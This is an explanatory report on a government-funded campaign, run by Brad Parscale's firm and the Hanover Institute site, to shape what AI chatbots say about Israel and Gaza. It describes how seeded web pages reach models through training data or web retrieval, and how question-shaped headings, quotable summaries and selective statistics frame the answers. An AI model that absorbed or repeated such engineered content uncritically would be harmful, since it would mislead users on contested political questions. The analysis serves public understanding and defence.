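# Israel's Parscale campaign and the exposure of AI chatbots to government-funded web content

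## How text on the web reaches a chatbot's answer

In September 2025 the government of Israel hired Brad Parscale, a US political strategist who had managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign, to promote its case online. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted in *Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create pro-Israel content* that his firm, Clock Tower X, had disclosed that it was working with the advertising group Havas. Part of the job was to influence what chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tell people about Israel. On 25 April 2026 the news outlet Axios reported in *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* that Parscale believed chatbots drew mostly on anti-Israel material, so his team worked with Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which his firm invests, to publish nine websites for AI systems to pick up. One site, Paxpoint,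 presents Israel as committed to peace and coexistence, and another, Fact Signal, argues that there is broad global agreement that Hamas is a terrorist organisation. The team also built a simulated AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites. They told Axios that popular chatbots were already using the material but gave no data, and Axios judged the effect unclear. Another Israeli-funded site, for a body called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, followed in August.

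Accounts of the campaign differ on how a website could influence a chatbot's answers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarising press reports, described training ChatGPT on new content. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the work is "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of it" when the system searches for information. These accounts describe separate mechanisms, which Klonick and DiResta (2026) distinguish in *Invisible Source Skew*. In training, a language model (the AI system that produces a chatbot's text) learns from an enormous body of writing before release. In retrieval, the chatbot searches for current information while it answers. A page can reach a chatbot through only one of the two.

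Suppose a government pays for a new website with a neutral name, and one page is titled "How many aid trucks enter Gaza each day?" The third paragraph gives a figure that suits the government. The footer names the funder, because US law requires people who work for foreign governments to label their material.

### Through training data

The first step is crawling, in which a program follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, and many have relied on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its October 2026 archive alone holds 2.16 billion pages. OpenAI took most of the training text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, from filtered Common Crawl data. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between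 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. The count doesn't include today's leading models, which came out later.

Common Crawl saves only part of the web. Its crawler prioritises addresses that are only a few links away from the core of the web, which puts the Gaza page at a disadvantage because few other sites link to it. The crawler can still save new pages, however. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 479 million addresses that the organisation had never visited before.

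Common Crawl largely leaves the next step, filtering, to others. The Mozilla Foundation describes this as the organisation's guiding principle, which is that the less it curates, the more freedom researchers have. Developers extract the readable text from the page's code, discard languages they do not want and screen out spam. *Common Crawl*, a glossary entry by the software vendor ZeroEntropy, estimates that roughly 5 to 10% of the bytes in one crawl survive as usable English. The losses include page code and foreign-language text, so a clean English page is more likely to survive than that figure implies. The Gaza page is tidy and sober in tone, so it would probably pass.

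An article may enter a chatbot's training data without its funding label. Extraction software tries to keep the article and drop the "boilerplate", meaning the menus, cookie notices and footers that recur across a site, and it can easily discard a label in the footer too. Developers also remove duplicate pages, and some methods, such as Meta's CCNet, remove repeated paragraphs, including a label that appears in identical words on every page of a site. (This step also limits mass publishing of identical text, since a thousand copies may be reduced to one, but reworded copies can get through.) A label in the article's opening sentence, phrased differently each time, would be more likely to survive.

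During training, the model predicts the surviving text piece by piece, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers according to the error. The model may memorise some passages, but it keeps no record of the pages they came from. The Gaza page can make the model slightly more likely to produce its figure or phrasing when somebody asks about aid trucks. Even if the label survived the cleaning, the model may give the figure without it. Developers then tune the model on sample answers and on ratings of its output, which can change how it handles a contested question regardless of what the web pages contained.

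When a chatbot answers from training alone, it gives no source because the model has no record of where the information came from. If a user asks for a reference and the chatbot does not search the web, the model can only generate one that sounds plausible.

This process takes months. The archive adds little to the delay, since Common Crawl gathered its June 2026 pages between 2 and 18 June and published them on 22 June. The rest of the time goes to filtering the data and to training, tuning and testing the model. The page has no effect on models whose training data was fixed before the crawl.

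### Through web retrieval

Klonick and DiResta explain that developers added retrieval partly because models produced made-up facts and had no information about events after their training ended. Products differ in the details, but the usual sequence is as follows.

1. A user asks, say, whether enough food is getting into Gaza. The system decides whether to search, and rewrites the question as one or more queries, perhaps "Gaza aid trucks per day".
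2. The queries go to a search index, a stored catalogue of web pages that the developer or a search company keeps up to date.
3. A ranking program orders the matches, using signals such as relevance, links from other sites and freshness.
4. The system takes some of the top pages, cuts them into passages, and places the passages that fit best before the model, next to the user's question.
5. The model writes an answer from those passages and from what it learned in training, and the chatbot attaches links to some of the pages.

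The Gaza page can be dropped at any of these steps, but it has advantages in search that it lacked in training. Its title nearly matches the rewritten query, and one short paragraph answers the question directly. If few other pages give a daily figure, it may rank high within days of publication.

On this route the label is most likely to disappear at the fourth step. The model receives the paragraph with the figure but not the footer, because the footer doesn't help answer a question about trucks. Even if the label reaches the model, the answer may omit it. The user then sees the figure and a link with the site's neutral name, and has to open the page and scroll to the bottom to find out who paid for it. In a survey of 27 countries and territories, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from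 a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news, so that is somewhat under half of those users.

Retrieval can bring a little-known site into many of a chatbot's answers. The Ballot Brief is a website about the 2026 US elections that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used nonprofit voter guides, but began linking often to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. Copilot also repeated one of the site's mistakes, crediting a senator with support for a bill that had passed before he took office.

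### How the two routes compare

| | Training data | Web retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months; only later models change | Hours or days, once a search index holds the page |
| What the user sees | No source | Links to some of the pages, rarely the funder |
| How a developer can correct it | Leave the page out of the next training set, or tune the model | Block or demote the site in search |
| What an outsider can measure | Whether a public archive holds the page | How often a chatbot cites the site |

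In practice, the routes differ most in how easily a developer can correct them. A developer who learns about the Gaza page can block its site, and the next search will exclude it. A model already trained on the page keeps what it learned until the developer tunes or replaces it. Copies of the text also remain in circulation, since nobody can alter Common Crawl's main archive files once the organisation has written them. In 2025 The Atlantic accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers who objected to its copying, a charge that its director, Rich Skrenta, called "untrue", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

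Outsiders can measure only one part of each route well. Anyone can search Common Crawl for a site's name because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, carries an index with one row for each crawled page. The counts show how often the crawler captured a site's pages, not how many people read them. They also do not show how much of that material reaches a chatbot, because each developer filters the archive in its own way and may use other data. With retrieval, a tester can ask the chatbot questions and count the links in its answers, which is much closer to what users experience. But the results depend on the wording of the questions and can change from one round to the next, as they did with Claude. A passage can also shape an answer without being linked, and a count of links would miss it.

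### Four terms

*Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means writing and structuring pages so that chatbots are more likely to retrieve and cite them. It is the successor to search engine optimization, which aims to get pages to the top of Google's results, and companies use it to sell ordinary products. The work Stouffer describes is GEO. GEO practitioners are also interested in the data used to train chatbots, and Common Crawl offers a free guide for practitioners on staying visible in "the crawl that trains them".

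*LLM grooming* (LLM stands for large language model) means publishing text in bulk so that language models absorb or repeat its claims. It can work by either route. Grooming relies on volume, whereas GEO can succeed with a single well-made page. The term is best known from a dispute over Russian websites.

*Data poisoning* means placing text in training data to change how a model behaves. It applies only to the training route, because looking up a page does not change the model.

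A *data void* is a topic on which few reliable pages exist, so a search returns whatever pages there are, reliable or not. A campaign can exploit a data void without creating it. For example, if nobody else has written about daily truck counts, the Gaza page has no competition in searches for them.

Critics of Israel's campaign do not always distinguish between training and retrieval. *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Quincy Institute, a Washington foreign-policy think tank, equates Parscale's aim with "LLM poisoning" and cites a contract that promises results in GPT conversations. That promise fits retrieval at least as well as training. The article also notes that most of the sites draw only a few hundred visitors a month, which suggests that the intended audience is not human but does not show whether the text reaches chatbots through training or retrieval.

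### How many people ask chatbots about news and politics

*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, found that 15% of US adults in August 2026 said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% were using chatbots for election information in mid-October, three weeks before the midterm elections. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com (2026) noted in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* that 71% of that group used them to check things they had heard elsewhere.

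The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, which matters if the chatbot has lost the label. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* pointed out that the same research showed no rise in Britain or the United States. Pew's increase does not necessarily contradict this, since Pew asked how often people get news from chatbots and the Reuters Institute asked about weekly use.

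None of these surveys asked about Israel or Gaza, and news use probably understates the exposure. Somebody who asks a chatbot why governments list Hamas as a terrorist group may not think of that as getting news. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, while 13% use them for news. Search engines also expose people who never open a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults at least sometimes come across these summaries. The Reuters Institute notes that Google withholds its summaries from some searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions, the kind that Paxpoint and Fact Signal set out to answer.

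## What the US foreign-agent filings show

Most of what the public knows about the campaign's aims and budget comes from filings that Clock Tower X had to make with the US Department of Justice. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires people who work for a foreign government or publish on its behalf to disclose that work, but does not prohibit it. The department posts the filings online.

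### What an agent must file

The department's registration form, which Clock Tower X completed for a new agreement in June 2026, sets out an agent's main duties. An agent must register within ten days of taking on a foreign client, and before starting the work. It must attach every written agreement with the client, including later changes, and state whether the work includes political activity. The Act defines political activity as anything intended to influence US officials, or any section of the American public, on US policy, so a website can qualify even if its publisher never contacts a politician. The signer declares under penalty of perjury that the form's contents are true.

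Further papers follow. Each employee who helps with the foreign client's work, apart from clerical staff, files a short form of their own, as a graphic designer at Clock Tower X did on 31 July 2026. Every six months the firm reports what it received and spent. These statements can be very detailed. Targeted Communications Global, another firm working for Israel, listed $7,500 of advertising in the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, and 48 contacts with Fox News, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push*. (Responsible Statecraft is the Quincy Institute's online magazine, and it has broken much of the news about the campaign.)

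The agent must also label what it publishes for the client and file copies. *A Strategic Power Move* (2026), an Allyvia article about a US nuclear power project in Israel, has a label at the foot of the page stating that Clock Tower X distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel" and that the Department of Justice has more information. The department's filing list shows 16 batches of material from the firm in July 2026, about one every two days. Anyone can therefore still read much of what the sites published, even if Clock Tower X later edits or deletes the pages.

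### The contract and its changes

Clock Tower X drafted its contract on 27 August 2025, Responsible Statecraft reported, and registered on 18 September under the number 7649. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), an anonymous article written with help from Claude, gives the signing date as 8 September. If that is right, the firm registered on the last day the law allowed.

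Parscale described the purpose of the work as a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. He also ticked a box confirming that a foreign government supervised Havas, and identified that government as the State of Israel, according to Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel*.

The price was $6 million: $1.5 million a month from Havas for four months, ending on 31 December 2025. Parscale's firm was to add matching funds, according to Shaw (2025), in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*. The firm promised, among other things:

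- at least 100 original videos, graphics, recordings or texts a month, and 5,000 variants of them
- at least 80% of the content for Gen Z (people born from about 1997 to 2012), on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, podcasts and similar outlets
- 50 million paid impressions a month, an impression being one showing of an advert or post, at an average price below $2 per thousand
- pro-Israel messages in the programmes of Salem Media, the conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer
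- monthly search engine optimization, using Market Brew's software
- "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations"

GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the type of language model behind ChatGPT, but the drafters seem to have used it to mean chatbots in general. The word "framing" suggests they cared about how a chatbot presents a subject as well as which facts it gives. The clause is much vaguer than the rest of the list. Reports on the contract quote monthly numbers for content and impressions, but no number for chatbots and no test of whether the firm had delivered.

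The contract's other numbers don't show what the chatbot work cost either. At $2 per thousand, the minimum quota of 50 million advert impressions would cost $100,000, a fifteenth of the monthly payment. The firm could therefore spend most of the money on other things, but the quota doesn't show how it would divide the rest.

The journalist Jack Poulson reported in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that a filing of 26 December had increased the contract's total to $9 million. The extra $3 million was an "advertising budget", according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*. In April 2026 Axios reported that Israel had paid Parscale's firm $9 million and had recently renewed the contract.

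Clock Tower X filed its first six-month statement on 18 May. It shows that Havas paid the firm $15 million in six instalments between 24 October 2025 and 3 March 2026, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game* (2026). That is $6 million more than the December contract provided for. The renewal that Axios mentioned may account for the difference, but no public report has matched the payments to an agreement.

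The largest increase came with the agreement dated 2 June 2026, which Clock Tower X filed five days later. Its payment schedule lists $4.5 million a month, three times the original rate, for "Digital Advertising" from April to October. The form again gives the purpose as combating antisemitism and describes the payments as a "monthly fee for services". Neither the form nor the schedule mentions websites or chatbots.

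### What the $46.5 million paid for

News reports often describe Parscale's deal as a $46.5 million contract. The figure matches the sum of two documents:

$15 million paid by 3 March + (7 × $4.5 million) scheduled from April = $46.5 million

The total therefore combines money Havas had paid with money it had agreed to pay. The next six-month statement should show how much of the agreed money Havas then paid.

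Many accounts also attribute the whole sum to one part of the campaign. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. One entry, *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), gives $46.5 million as the cost of a campaign to influence chatbots. Ten days earlier, *Israel Uses AI-Generated Messages in US Influence Campaign* (2026) attributed "tens of millions of dollars" to text messages. Both entries describe the same campaign, and neither figure is the cost of the activity it is attributed to.

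In November 2025, Americans began receiving texts from senders with names such as John and Sara, who claimed to represent "Friends for Peace" or "Partners in Peace" and asked for their views on Israel. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* found no organisations matching these descriptions, but the messages linked to Clock Tower X's websites and videos. When a woman in Alabama told "John" that she got much of her news from X, he replied with a video that portrayed the suffering in Gaza as fabricated. A lawyer who specialises in FARA told the magazine that such texts should carry the same kind of label as the websites. In one exchange, the sender did acknowledge the link to Israel.

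In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that AI wrote the messages and that millions had been sent, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. By then the six-month statement had already shown that Clock Tower X passed on $13 million of its $15 million to other firms, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media*, published jointly with The Intercept. The largest sum, $6 million, went to SparkFire Technologies, which leads the texting. SparkFire is an "AI chatbot company" in the sense that its own software converses with people by text, analyses their replies and uses the results to target later messages. This software has nothing to do with what ChatGPT says. The company advertises a 45% conversion rate, but it has an interest in reporting a high number, and the figure is weak evidence that nearly half the recipients changed their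 minds about Israel.

Just under $5 million went to Portman Road Strategies, a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. A Salem Media subsidiary received over $500,000 for adverts, and Three Tech, a software developer, received almost as much.

The campaign also paid social media influencers. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) summarises an investigation by Time magazine. Three people familiar with the work told Time that influencers received suggested wording for posts in private group chats. Their pay depended on how many people the posts reached and how many responded. One of them, Eyal Yakoby, told Time that he was paid to combat antisemitism and was never paid to promote views he did not already hold. US officials suspected that the network had also campaigned against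 President Trump's June ceasefire with Iran, after several influencers posted nearly identical criticism of it. Parscale denied this but agreed that one of his goals was to keep young conservatives on Israel's side.

SparkFire, Portman Road and Salem together received about $11.5 million of the first $15 million. If none of that paid for websites, about $3.5 million was left to cover the sites, Clock Tower X's staff and software, and any profit. This estimate could be too low for the websites, because Portman Road's consulting may have included work on them. Of the 18 people on Clock Tower X's team, 14 were employees of Convergence Media, another firm that Shields leads. The sites could also have cost far less than $3.5 million, since publishing articles is cheap.

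No such estimate is possible for the later $31.5 million, because every line of the schedule has the same label. Taken literally, it would mean that none of the money paid for websites. That is unlikely, because the sites were still publishing. Clock Tower X's *The U.S.-Israel Partnership Is One of America's Smartest Strategic Investments* (2026) appeared on one of them, Econora, on 17 July. Even complete invoices might not give a separate price for influencing chatbots. The texting campaign sent people links to Allyvia, so the same page could serve both human readers and AI systems.

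The schedule ends on 31 October 2026, and no public report shows whether Israel and Havas renewed it. Clock Tower X was still registering new staff at the end of July, but The Guardian reported that some Israeli officials had told the press they were unhappy with Parscale's results for the money.

### How the money travels from Israel to the US firms

Israel pays Clock Tower X through intermediaries. The Foreign Ministry works through LaPam, the government's advertising agency, which engages Havas. Havas Media Germany, a Frankfurt company in the group, then hires and pays firms in the United States.

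The Guardian found five US firms whose registrations list Havas as the intermediary, while Responsible Statecraft counted seven that had registered within a year. They include Clock Tower X and Piro, which runs the Hanover site and has a $1 million contract. The Jerusalem Post reported that $900,000 of this was for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", and that Piro's filing lists two Israeli officials it works with. One of them, Eran Shayovitch, is also Parscale's contact at the Foreign Ministry.

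FARA requires filings from the American firms at the end of this chain but not from the German Havas company in the middle. Havas's US subsidiary was previously registered as an agent of Israel, so it had to itemise its income. For the six months before 31 October 2023, it reported $2,951,745 from its German sister company. It ended its registration on 31 October 2025, a week after Havas made its first payment to Clock Tower X. The German company now pays the American firms directly and does not have to file because FARA treats it as a foreign client.

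As a result, nobody can look up the cost of the whole effort in one place. The Guardian calculated a total of $24.9 million for two firms by adding Clock Tower X's $15 million to the $9.9 million that Targeted Communications Global received between October and December 2025. Israeli records don't supply the missing figures. LaPam published an award of €50 million to Havas in March 2023 for buying media abroad, but that contract expired a year later. The Guardian searched LaPam's records up to 5 August 2026 and found no later award to Havas. The public therefore can't see what Israel pays Havas, what instructions come with the money, or how much Havas keeps.

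Even the firms that file leave gaps. Targeted Communications Global disclosed $750,000 in payments involving an unnamed "U.S.-based consulting firm." Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute told Responsible Statecraft that the law requires the name. Businesses that take the money can also be unsure who is behind it. The Daily Caller told the magazine that its sales representative had dealt with an advertiser called "LAPAM" and had not known what it was.

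### The Parscale sites

In March 2026 the Washington Examiner listed eleven websites that Clock Tower X runs for Israel. Eight of them were already on the list Poulson drew from roughly 100 filings around the turn of the year.

| Site | Theme | On Poulson's earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| Allyvia | How the alliance with Israel benefits Americans | Yes |
| Culturavia | Religious and cultural ties between the two countries | Yes |
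| Econora | Trade, investment and economic cooperation | Yes |
| Innovascope | Israeli technology and joint innovation | Yes |
| Paxpoint | Israel as a country that seeks peace, especially through the Abraham Accords with Arab states | Yes |
| Justorium | Legal arguments in Israel's favour, and complaints of bias on Wikipedia | Yes |
| Fact Signal | Fact-checks of criticism of Israel | Yes |
| Feeding You Fiction | Videos against press coverage of Gaza | Yes |
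| Compassion Pulse | The human cost of war, told through stories critical of Israel's enemies | No |
| Cognitura | How radical groups recruit members | No |
| Truth About Iran | Criticism of Iran | No |

Published counts differ mainly because people counted different things at different times. Poulson counted nine "brands": the eight sites above and Allies for Peace, a YouTube channel. Responsible Statecraft also reported eleven websites but included Allies for Peace, so its list differs slightly from the Examiner's. In April, Axios reported nine sites meant for AI systems, which may leave out one or two aimed mainly at people, such as the video-led Feeding You Fiction. In August, the Guardian reported finding seven of the sites in Common Crawl's archive but did not name them. The Examiner's count is the most useful because it names every site, though Clock Tower X may have opened or closed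 sites since.

The filed pages also show how far the work went beyond its declared purpose. Some pages do concern hostility to Israel. Clock Tower X's *Feeding You Fiction* (2025), for example, accuses news outlets of amplifying Hamas's lies. But a page about investment returns has little to do with antisemitism, and neither does much of what the sites published after the US and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reports that the sites were publishing articles in favour of the war within days. One claimed that Iranians were "already seeing in these strikes the possibility of liberation". Others linked anti-war protesters to funding networks connected with the Chinese Communist Party.

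### What the filings can prove

The filings are strong evidence of intent. The clause about GPT conversations is in the contract itself, and Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search engines and chatbots. The filings also show that Havas paid Clock Tower X on Israel's behalf, and they preserve the text of many pages and the dates the firm submitted them.

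The filings cannot show that any chatbot changed its answers. FARA requires an agent to disclose its contracts, money and publications, but not its results. A filed copy of an Allyvia article proves that the article existed, but not that a crawler saved the page, a developer kept it for training, or a chatbot ever retrieved it. The contract's measure of success would not show this either. According to the Examiner, Clock Tower X's performance depends on "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, who may have seen an advert, a text message or an influencer's post without ever asking a chatbot about Israel.

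## How the pages were designed for chatbots

Parscale's team told Axios in April 2026 that it had tested its websites on Market Brew's simulated AI platform and concluded that AI platforms are most likely to pick up text with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, described the goal as information that is "structured, sourced, and aligned", presumably using "aligned" to mean close to what people ask.

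Chatbots retrieve passages rather than whole pages, so a paragraph that makes sense on its own has an advantage over one that depends on the rest of the article. Named sources and a sober tone might make the model more likely to use a passage once it has retrieved it. But the simulation is weak evidence that any of these features work on a real chatbot. Its results depend on how Market Brew built it, and outsiders cannot check how closely it resembles ChatGPT or Gemini. The team declined to release data, so nobody else knows how much more often the simulation selected a well-sourced page than a poorly sourced one.

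Stouffer's claim that such work only makes facts eligible for retrieval is right about the mechanism but understates the influence that retrieval gives a publisher. Whoever supplies the passages influences which facts the answer includes. If the only passage about aid gives the number of trucks that entered Gaza but omits how much food reached households, the answer can be accurate and still misleading. Clock Tower X's contract promised "framing results", a more ambitious goal than eligibility.

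The Parscale sites do not always follow the recipe closely. Econora's article calling the US-Israel partnership one of "America's Smartest Strategic Investments" has the headline of an opinion piece, and few people would type those words into a chatbot. The Hanover site, which went online in August 2026, follows the recipe much more closely.

### The Hanover site

Politico revealed the site that month in an investigation listed in the AI Incident Database (2026) as *Israeli PR wants to answer your ChatGPT questions*. Piro, the New York media company behind the site, belongs to Daniel Rosenberg, a film producer, and Timothy Piper. Politico found that a US startup called Res built and operated the site, according to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026).

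Res sells GEO as a service. Its platform analyses how chatbots find and present sources, then shows companies how to write content that chatbots are likely to cite, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (2026). Piro advertises a similar service called "AI Story Optimization". 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes Piro's claim to map "every surface the models read", including Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts and publishers' pages, and to score each one by its influence on chatbots' answers. In a LinkedIn post, Rosenberg described looking for places where a brand's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing", which are the data voids discussed earlier.

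Piro's filings are less explicit than Clock Tower X's. They do not mention influencing language models, according to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. A work order of 20 July 2026, which The Jerusalem Post examined, describes a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" that would produce "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel. Rosenberg told Politico that his firm was countering misinformation with verifiable facts. This aim is compatible with writing for chatbots, and chatbots were probably the main audience, given the firm's advertising, the choice of Res and the format of the pages.

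The Guardian counted 124 reports published on the site between 6 and 14 August, totalling more than 560,000 words (Wullman, 2026, *124 reports in nine days*). That is almost 14 reports a day, averaging about 4,500 words each. The site released 73 of the reports on 12 and 13 August alone.

Some pages carry earlier dates. The Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) is dated 26 June, almost a month before the work order, and marked as updated on 6 August. Piro filed it with the Department of Justice on 7 August. The June date may be when the report was written, but it does not show that the report was publicly available then. The distinction matters when comparing chatbots' answers from before and after the site appeared.

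Nearly every headline is a question a user might ask a chatbot, such as "Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?" or "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports have no named authors. Hanover's website says this is because a finding should depend on its sources, not its author's reputation, and because the subject attracts harassment. Wullman, citing The Guardian, writes that the institute appears to have no legal existence anywhere. Its terms of use invoke the law of the state where it "is established" but do not name the state.

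The site originally claimed to have no external funding, according to +972 Magazine. By the time The Jerusalem Post examined it, the site said it was government-funded and therefore did not describe itself as "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". The footer names Piro, Havas and LaPam.

404 Media also found an llms.txt file on the site. This is a plain text file that guides AI systems to a website's main pages, much as a sitemap guides search engines. Adding one takes little effort, some publishing tools create it automatically, and AI systems don't have to read it. The file suggests that the site's builders had AI systems in mind, but it is poor evidence that any chatbot treated the site differently.

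### Whether AI wrote the reports

Two news outlets ran Hanover articles through software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. 404 Media tested three with Pangram, which classed everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. In *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), Responsible Statecraft reports that GPTZero flagged eleven of twelve randomly chosen articles as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence.

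Three articles are too few to say much about the whole site, but the random sample of twelve is more informative. GPTZero flagged all twelve, which would imply that AI wrote at least roughly three-quarters of the reports if the detector never made mistakes. But detectors do make mistakes, and GPTZero's low rate of false alarms is the company's own claim. Detectors may also misclassify formulaic academic prose, in which case the same error could recur across many articles. Neither test can show how much a person planned, checked or edited the text.

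Like the detector results, the pace of publication suggests that the reports were written with AI. A small team could hardly have written 73 long reports by hand in two days, though it could have prepared them earlier. Some of the prose is also very odd. 404 Media found the sentence "The reframe is the denominator" in a report on food in Gaza.

Using AI to write reports mainly makes them faster and cheaper to produce. A publisher who can generate a sourced report in minutes can publish a separate page for every question that users might ask. AI authorship does not make a report false, and it need not affect whether a chatbot retrieves it.

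### One report in detail

The Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) shows how a page can serve both retrieval and framing. It is dated 10 August, and Piro filed it the next day.

The headline is a question that closely matches what a user would type. Eight section headings are also questions, and a list near the end adds eight more, so a single page can match 17 queries. Under most of these questions, the first sentence or two gives a complete answer, which means a search system can extract the answer to "Has any court convicted Israel of war crimes in Gaza?" without the surrounding paragraphs.

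That answer also frames a question about Israel's conduct, whether it is committing war crimes, as a question about court rulings. Its summary begins, "No court has entered a verdict on war crimes in Gaza". It adds that there have been no trials or convictions, and that the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant in November 2024 on the lowest of its three standards of proof. Only a later section explains that there has been no trial because the court cannot try suspects in their absence and nobody has executed the warrants. A chatbot that used only the summary could report that there is no verdict without explaining why there could not be one yet.

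The summary does acknowledge that three investigative bodies have found war crimes, and the main text names them as a UN commission of inquiry, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. But the five "Key Findings", which are short and easy to quote, leave these conclusions out. They cover:

- the court's three standards of proof
- the amount of food that entered Gaza, according to COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry unit that coordinates aid
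- the amount of aid that Israel's army says it delivered or coordinated
- the fall in Gaza's population, according to the Palestinian statistics office
- the share of antisemitic comments on British media outlets' Facebook pages in May 2021

The food figure, 1,778,363 metric tons, follows the GEO recipe because it is precise and has a named source. It covers 10 October 2025 to 7 June 2026. The court issued its warrants, which include the charge of starvation as a method of warfare, in November 2024. Food that arrived a year later cannot show whether Israel starved civilians before the warrants were issued. Both dates are on the page, but readers have to notice the mismatch themselves.

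Hanover's caveats are unusually thorough. It warns that COGAT is a party to the events, that nobody has independently verified its figures, and that suppliers declared the weights themselves. For Gaza's 2.13 million people, the total comes to about 3.5 kilograms of food per person per day, roughly twice what people normally eat, so it matters whether the weights are right and where the food went. The caveats make the page more accurate and also make it look like careful research.

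Hanover describes Israel's aid figures as one party's own reporting, and the UN and human rights conclusions as findings that are not court judgments. Both descriptions are fair, but together they can give the impression that little is known and that all the evidence is equally weak. An investigation of specific attacks is a very different kind of evidence from a ministry's count of its own deliveries.

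The source list is less balanced than the text. Of its 13 entries, five are Israeli government publications and three come from organisations that dispute accusations against Israel. The list omits the reports by the UN commission, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, although a whole section of the text discusses them. The entries have no clickable links, according to 404 Media, so they are harder to check.

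The last part of the report, on antisemitism, describes studies of Facebook comments and attitudes towards Jews. The conclusion suggests that talk of war crimes spreads along with older prejudices, though Hanover concedes that none of the studies measures whether the legal accusations are accurate. The topic fits the institute's stated mission, but a user who asks a chatbot about the war may receive an answer about the motives of Israel's critics.

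### Patterns across the sites

The same elements recur in other Hanover reports. The Guardian, as cited by Wullman, found that 20 of the 124 reports pointed out that no court had issued a final verdict on an accusation, and that 55 attributed figures to "a party to the events", a phrase they used for both Palestinian and Israeli figures. Eighty-eight reports cited the study of Facebook comments a total of 454 times, or about five times each.

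The choice of opening statistic can be as important as the wording. The Hanover Institute's *Was the Gaza Campaign Unrestrained Against an Undefended Population?* (2026) sets out to compare several sources, including a household survey in the medical journal The Lancet and the Gaza health ministry's tally. Its first sentence, however, cites Israel's own count from the 2014 war, which classified at least 44% of those killed as militants. A chatbot that used only that passage would answer a question about the recent war with one side's figure for the 2014 war.

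Hanover also produces its own statistics. For its report on explainer videos, it used an AI model to read the transcripts of 36 popular YouTube videos about Israel and Gaza. It found that 19 of the videos stated at least one contested claim as fact. Of the 50 claims it verified, 30 favoured the Palestinian narrative and 19 favoured the Israeli one. Original numbers are useful in GEO because no other website has them, but they depend heavily on the publisher's definitions. For example, Hanover counted a statement that Israel had killed more than 64,000 Palestinians as a contested claim, along with assertions about who rightfully owns the land.

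The Hanover Institute also directly studied which sources a chatbot cites. For *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), its researchers asked ChatGPT 20 versions of the question with web search switched on and classified every source it cited. ChatGPT rejected the conspiracy theory each time, relying on fact-checkers, an encyclopedia and official pages. The report presents this as research on antisemitism, and the method is reasonable for that purpose. The same data would also help someone who wanted to know what kind of page ChatGPT cites, though nothing in the report shows that Piro or Res used it that way.

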